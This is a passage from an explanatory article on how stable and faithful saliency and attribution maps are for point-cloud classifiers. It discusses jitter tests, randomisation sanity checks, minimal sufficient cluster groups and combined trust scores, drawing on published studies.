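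An optional step replaces each weight with the average over the point's nearest neighbours. If jitter changed 12 neighbouring weights independently, the average would vary about 3.5 times less than a single weight. Neighbouring points share much of their input, so the actual reduction is probably smaller. The step was meant to make sparse maps cover whole regions.

On scans of blood vessels in which experts had marked aneurysms, the best of these maps matched the markings with a score of 0.613 out of 1, compared with 0.320 for the saliency map of Zheng and colleagues on the same transformer network. With PointNet, the corresponding scores were 0.254 and 0.243, so a network with built-in scores isn't automatically easy to interpret.

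De Vries and colleagues trained their classifiers on clean clouds and tested them with increasing numbers of noisy points. They found that DGCNN kept more of its accuracy with the new pooling than with the original. They measured the predictions but did not compare the point scores before and after adding noise. Their test also varied how many points were noisy, whereas jitter moves all of them.

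Gaussian noise has a more central role in *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection*, by Miao, Luo and colleagues (2022). During training, one part of their network chooses how much Gaussian noise to add to each point's coordinates, and another part must classify the noisy cloud. The training objective is

classification loss + β Σᵢ KL( N(0, Σᵢ) ‖ N(0, σI) )

Here Σᵢ is the 3-by-3 covariance matrix of the noise for point i, β is a weight unrelated to the β above, and KL measures how far that noise departs from a fixed standard level. The first term rewards the network for reducing the noise where accurate positions matter, while the second keeps the noise near the standard level. Points that end up with little noise count as important, so a point's score reflects how much noise the classifier can tolerate there.

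The matrix also shows which directions matter. In simulated particle collisions, moving a point along a particle's track affects the prediction less than moving it sideways. The direction in which the most noise was tolerated came within about 5 degrees of the particle's true direction, compared with 23 degrees for an estimate from gradients. With DGCNN, the scores separated relevant from irrelevant points with an accuracy measure of 95.5, compared with 65.9 for gradient scores and 50 for chance. The method did much worse on protein data, at 51.8.

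Miao and colleagues also soften the neighbour graph. They rebuild it from the noisy coordinates, include about one and a half times the usual number of neighbours, and give each link a weight that falls with distance. If the weights are close to zero at the end of the list, swapping the last neighbour for the next one hardly changes the features. Smoother pooling alone does not remove the jumps that such swaps can cause.

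They describe their maps as more stable than those of earlier methods. The scores for the collision data, which measure agreement with known patterns, do vary less over repeated results, with a standard deviation of 0.3 against 1.6 for gradients. But two maps can agree equally well with a pattern and still highlight different points, so this spread does not measure how much a map changes when someone adds jitter to a cloud.

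## What stability and instability say about trust

Suppose a jitter test gives a clear result. At sigma 0.01 the airplane keeps its class, but the six highest-scoring clusters in its explanation map change almost completely. Many people would conclude that the map was never worth trusting. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defended the requirement behind this conclusion, which is that similar inputs should not get substantially different explanations. The full argument has three steps:

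1. Two nearly identical clouds with the same predicted class get that class for the same reasons.
2. A faithful explanation map shows those reasons.
3. The maps of the two clouds should therefore match, and an explainer whose maps don't match is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the first step the prediction assumption. They say that researchers rely on it, and leave whether it is true to later work. They also point out that it is better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it. One pair of clouds with different maps is enough to disprove faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a huge number of inputs.

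Even if the first two steps are right, they show only that at least one map is wrong when the reasons are the same and the maps differ. The comparison doesn't show which map is wrong. Every explainer will also fail on some inputs, because a map simplifies what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input. An explainer might be good enough for airplanes at sigma 0.005 and poor for chairs at sigma 0.02.

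### Same class, different reasons

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested the first step on text. They needed to see which words a network used without relying on an explainer, so they built a network with two stages. The first stage picks about a fifth of the words in a sentence, and the second decides from those words alone whether the sentence is positive or negative. They then replaced 10 percent of the words with close synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the predicted class but changed which words the first stage picked as much as possible.

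For 31.8 percent of the sentences, they found a version in which the network selected none of the same words, even counting synonyms as the same word. The share rose to 50.5 percent when they replaced 20 percent of the words. A faithful map has to change completely for these sentences, and a stability test would lower the explainer's score for that change.

The changes were targeted, so the experiment doesn't show how often random noise has this effect. A network that picks a few words and drops the rest may also switch more easily than one that uses every word, although max pooling selects points in a similar way. Ju and colleagues add that an unchanged class is weak evidence of unchanged reasons. Random reasoning would keep the class half the time with two classes, but only 2.5 percent of the time with the 40 classes of ModelNet40. Even with 40 classes, a network can keep the same class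 for different reasons, because it can recognise an airplane by many different parts.

They suggest testing explainers on more robust networks and excluding low-confidence predictions. The second suggestion is doubtful for noisy point clouds, since PointNet++ stays far too confident as simulated scanner error grows.

*ExSum* (2022) gives a simpler example, a decision tree that first splits its inputs on one feature. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree may use completely different features. The correct explanations then differ, however close the inputs are. DGCNN can behave somewhat like this when a small shift changes which points it links. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* treats the loss of stability as unavoidable in such cases, because a faithful explanation of an over-sensitive network must also be sensitive.

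The switch is easy to observe in PointNet, where the critical points are exactly the points that supplied the pooled features. A list of them is therefore always correct about the pooling step. But in the two-point example, where A's value is only slightly higher than B's, a little jitter can replace A with B, so the list can be unstable even though it is correct both before and after the jitter.

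Whether the network's reasons have changed depends on the level at which they are described. The classifier behind the pooling step receives almost the same number from B as it did from A, so at that level almost nothing has changed. A description in terms of airplane parts also stays the same if A and B are neighbours on the tail fin, but it changes if they are the two wing tips. A jump between neighbouring points on the tail therefore doesn't count against the claim that the network relies on the tail. Anyone who argues from instability has to say at which level the reasons should match and compare the maps at that level.

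### Several groups that each suffice

A map can also change because the network has several good reasons for its prediction and the map shows only one of them. In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez make this idea precise for point clouds. They divide a cloud into clusters, keep a group C of them, and replace every other cluster with a random patch from the training data, scaled and moved to fit the gap. Write P(C) for the resulting cloud, f for the network and y for its original prediction. C is a minimal sufficient group if

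Pr[ f(P(C)) = y ] ≥ t, and Pr[ f(P(D)) = y ] < t for every smaller group D inside C

where t is a threshold that the user chooses. Suppose t is 0.9 and the group consists of the tail fin and the left wing. The network then still predicts "airplane" for at least 90 percent of the random clouds that keep both clusters, and neither cluster achieves this alone.

On ModelNet40, Xing and Lagniez use 16 clusters and allow groups of up to six, which makes 14,892 possible groups. A logic solver proposes small groups, favouring clusters that did well in earlier trials. For each proposal, the software draws random replacements until a confidence interval for the probability lies entirely above or below t, or it reaches a limit on draws.

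When a group fails, the software also rules out every smaller group inside it. This assumes that adding a cluster never makes a sufficient group insufficient. A cluster that looks like part of a different object could break this assumption, so the software might miss a smaller group that would have passed.

The groups it found for PointNet preserved the prediction in 90.2 percent of random replacements, compared with 84.8 percent for the best of four rule-based explainers. For PointMLP, a newer network, the figures were 87.0 and 65.8 percent.

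The guarantee holds for one input, one division into clusters, one way of replacing clusters and one threshold. Jitter changes the input and also changes the clusters unless the user carries them over. Xing and Lagniez warn against reading the groups as causal evidence or a safety certificate.

The search can also miss alternatives, because once it has found a sufficient group, it looks only for smaller ones. If the tail fin and left wing are sufficient together, and so are the nose and right wing, the map shows only the pair the solver proposed first.

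Noise can change which pair of parts the map selects. Suppose the tail fin and left wing preserve the prediction with probability 0.91 on the clean cloud and 0.89 on the jittered one, while the nose and right wing preserve it with probability 0.89 on the clean cloud and 0.91 on the jittered one. With a threshold t of 0.9, the map moves from the first pair to the second. The two maps have a Jaccard index of 0, although each probability changed by only 0.02.

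A user can check for this by keeping the old clusters and testing the old group on the jittered cloud. With 400 random replacements, the standard error of a probability near 0.9 is 0.015. If the tail fin and left wing still preserve the prediction about 89 percent of the time, the first map describes the jittered cloud nearly as well as it did the clean one. Explainers with graded scores, such as LIME, are less prone to this problem because they can assign some importance to all four clusters.

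### When instability is still a warning

How much instability matters depends partly on what the user wants to learn. Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that robustness is desirable to the extent that people want to find real patterns in the world. An engineer who asks why a network misclassified one recorded cloud may accept an explanation that is true only of that cloud. Someone who wants to claim that the network recognises airplanes by their tails needs a pattern that also appears in a second scan of the same airplane.

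Hancox-Li also warns that unstable explanations can be a moral hazard in some settings. A company could, for instance, generate many maps of a disputed decision and publish the most convenient one.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of stability. It argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, and that faithful, robust explanations from different methods should share themes. This is reasonable if the methods make unrelated errors, which rarely agree, but methods that share a bias can agree on a wrong answer.

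A more informative test compares the explainer's sensitivity with the network's. The relative stability measures compare the size of the changes. Tan (2025), in *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision*, proposes a related check called sensitivity consistency, which compares where the changes occur. It perturbs many random parts of the input and records how much the prediction and the explanation change each time. It then maps where each is sensitive and computes the correlation between the two maps. If disturbing an airplane's tail changes the explanation but not the prediction, the instability more likely comes from the explainer than from the network.

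### Stable maps that ignore the network

Stability is a much weaker reason to trust an explanation than instability is to distrust it, since a map that gives every cloud the same scores is perfectly stable. Real explainers can come close to doing this.

In *InfoCons*, Li and colleagues compared the 200 highest-scoring points for four networks with three very different types of design. Zheng and colleagues' map, which multiplies a gradient by the squared distance from the cloud's centre, selected similar points for all four, clustered at the object's corners. Li and colleagues attribute this to the method's use of the centre, which favours distant points such as a wing tip whichever network makes the prediction.

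This advantage is also very stable. Jitter with sigma 0.01 typically changes the squared distance of a point on the unit sphere by about 2 percent. Noise therefore hardly affects the part of the score that does not depend on the network, and a high stability score could come largely from that part.

However, the comparison is visual, and networks trained on the same objects may in fact all rely on corners. Removing the points that this map selects hurts PointNet's performance far more than removing random ones. The map must therefore be related to what the network uses, but its similarity across networks makes it a poor tool for telling them apart.

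Li and colleagues' own explainer trains a small extra network to decide how much of each point's features to keep. Gaussian noise replaces the rest. Training maximises

E[ log q(y | z) ] − β · KL( z ‖ noise )

where z stands for the partly replaced features, q for the prediction made from them, and KL for how far they differ from pure noise. The first term rewards keeping whatever the prediction needs, and the second penalises keeping anything else. With this map, removing DGCNN's 500 highest-scoring points lowered accuracy to 73.5 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for the map of Zheng and colleagues. The noise here acts on internal features, so its use in training doesn't show that the map is stable when someone jitters the coordinates.

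### Scrambling the network

Damaging a network can show whether a map depends on it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. If an explainer describes what a network has learned, its map should change a great deal. In another version of the check, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it fitted more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

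Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test of randomizing the network's weights. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network. For point clouds, the equivalent would be a program that marks corners and sharp edges from the coordinates alone. Its maps of an airplane would look sensible and could be quite stable under mild jitter.

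For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores reflected this similarity. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The method multiplies an average gradient by the input's difference from a baseline, so the input's shape can remain visible regardless of the gradient.

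In *Assessing the Reliability of Integrated Gradients-Based Saliency Maps*, Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2024) ran both versions of the check on point clouds. They used RandLA-Net to label each point in scans of Paris streets, and explained three classes (buildings, vegetation and road markings) with three baselines each. Rank correlations between the original maps and those of a network with random weights ranged from −0.238 to 0.189, whether or not the maps kept their signs. For a network trained on shuffled labels, the correlations with the original maps ranged from −0.097 to 0.106. These correlations are low enough that integrated gradients clearly passed by this standard.

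Passing randomisation checks did not make the maps correct, which fits Sarpong and Commey's view that such checks are necessary but not sufficient. When Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues removed the points with the highest signed scores, the average class probability rose, although it should have fallen. Absolute scores gave more sensible results, so the method apparently found influential points but often got the direction of their influence wrong. The maps also changed with the choice of baseline.

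The randomisation check is also easy to pass for a bad reason. An explainer that returned random scores would pass because its correlation would be near zero every time. The Paris pipeline samples neighbourhoods and points at random, so two runs on the same trained network could differ too, and the study's reference values don't measure that difference because they come from random maps. A jitter test helps because random scores fail it badly. A constant map passes the jitter test but fails the randomisation check, so an explainer that passes both is neither constant nor random, though it can still have the wrong signs.

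A failed check also needs careful interpretation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that explainers can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, such as the choice of task or a decision to drop the signs of the attributions. The order of scrambling matters for PointNet's critical points. Scrambling only the final classifier leaves them unchanged, because they depend on the layers before the pooling step. This shows that the map leaves out the classifier, but the map still depends on the weights in those earlier layers.

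Many critical points would probably stay near the object's extremities even if all the weights were random. A feature that is a weighted sum of the coordinates always has its maximum at an outer corner of the cloud. The shape alone should therefore make the maps of a trained and a scrambled PointNet somewhat similar.

### Combining stability and faithfulness in one score

Since neither property implies the other, some researchers measure both and combine the results. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score:

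T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1

R is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original explanation and those of copies with added Gaussian noise. F is meant to show whether the highest-scoring features matter to the prediction. To compute it, they replace the top k features with their average values, and for each k they take

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. F is the mean over several values of k. They used ten noisy copies per input, with sigma 0.1, and weighted R and F equally.

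This test added plain Gaussian noise to a table of 253 records about food security in Madagascar, not to point clouds. In a point cloud scaled to the unit sphere, a sigma of 0.1 would be nearly twice the gap between neighbouring points.

As printed, the formula for F gives an F_k close to 1 when removing the top features changes almost nothing, which is a sign of an unfaithful explanation. The paper instead interprets high values as a sign of a faithful one. The published scores follow the printed formula, so the table below uses 1 − F instead. Random forest and XGBoost are classifiers built from many decision trees.

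| Classifier and explainer | Robustness R | Published Trust Score | Trust Score with 1 − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.55 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.812 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.799 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.47 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.52 |

LIME on the neural network drops from second place to last. The new leader, SHAP on XGBoost, is not especially trustworthy either, because for some records it gave every feature a score of zero. To make the divergence computable, Ralinirina and colleagues add a tiny constant to each score, which turns an all-zero explanation into a uniform one. Two uniform explanations match perfectly, which helps explain the robustness of 0.978. Removing 3 features also changed XGBoost's output about as much as removing 82, so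 F could not distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

A weighted sum also lets a high score on one property offset a low score on the other. With equal weights, a constant map gets at least 0.5 even if its faithfulness is zero. Multiplying the two scores would give it zero. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) has a more basic version of the problem, since its "credibility index" for business data measures only stability. The index penalises changes among the top-ranked features most heavily, but an explanation that never changed would receive no penalty.

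Separate scores for faithfulness and robustness are more useful than one combined score. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the right balance between these and other properties depends on the task, and a reader can't adjust that balance in a combined score.

Faithfulness scores need a separate check because they can depend on how the input is altered. Ju and colleagues compared three explainers for text, and a different one came first depending on whether they deleted words, substituted likely alternatives or used blank padding. For point clouds, one can delete points, move them to the centre or replace them with other patches. A map should be called faithful only if it scores well under more than one of these alterations.

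### What a user may conclude

A map that is both stable and faithful supports a conclusion about the network, at least for similar clouds. Li and colleagues examined clouds that DGCNN had misclassified and linked confusion between "plant" and "flower pot" to how the network treated the pot. If the pot keeps its high score in jittered copies and removing it changes the prediction, a developer has good reason to add training examples that separate the two classes more clearly. This evidence covers only a few objects, so the developer should check other plants before concluding that the network generally relies on the pot.

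If the map is faithful but unstable, the problem is probably the network. For example, the high scores might move from the pot's rim to the leaves, while removal tests confirm each map for its own cloud. Replacing the explainer would then only hide the change in which points the network relies on. The developer could show several maps side by side and try training the network on jittered clouds.

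Li and colleagues also applied InfoCons to objects that PointPillars, a lidar object detector, had missed in street scenes, and they suggest that InfoCons maps could help inspectors find the causes of accidents. A faithful map is useful to an inspector with one recorded scan even if the map is unstable, because the inspector's question is about that scan. But an unstable map would not justify a claim about what the detector relied on a moment later, when the car and its surroundings had moved.

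Stability is most misleading when the map is unfaithful, because every repetition seems to confirm it. In the Paris scans, the map for vegetation highlighted a large part of the road surface. Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned something unintended, or that their cut-off for extreme scores may have produced the highlights. The road could stay highlighted under jitter in either case. A better test is to remove the road points and see whether the nearby trees lose their label. If they keep it, the network isn't relying on the road and doesn't need retraining to ignore it.

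When a map is neither stable nor faithful, users can't draw conclusions about the network from its high scores, but the cause may be easy to fix. For example, LIME failed on an airplane when every point was its own cluster, but gave a usable map with 32 clusters. Users can try fewer clusters or more removal patterns and repeat both tests before giving up on the explainer.
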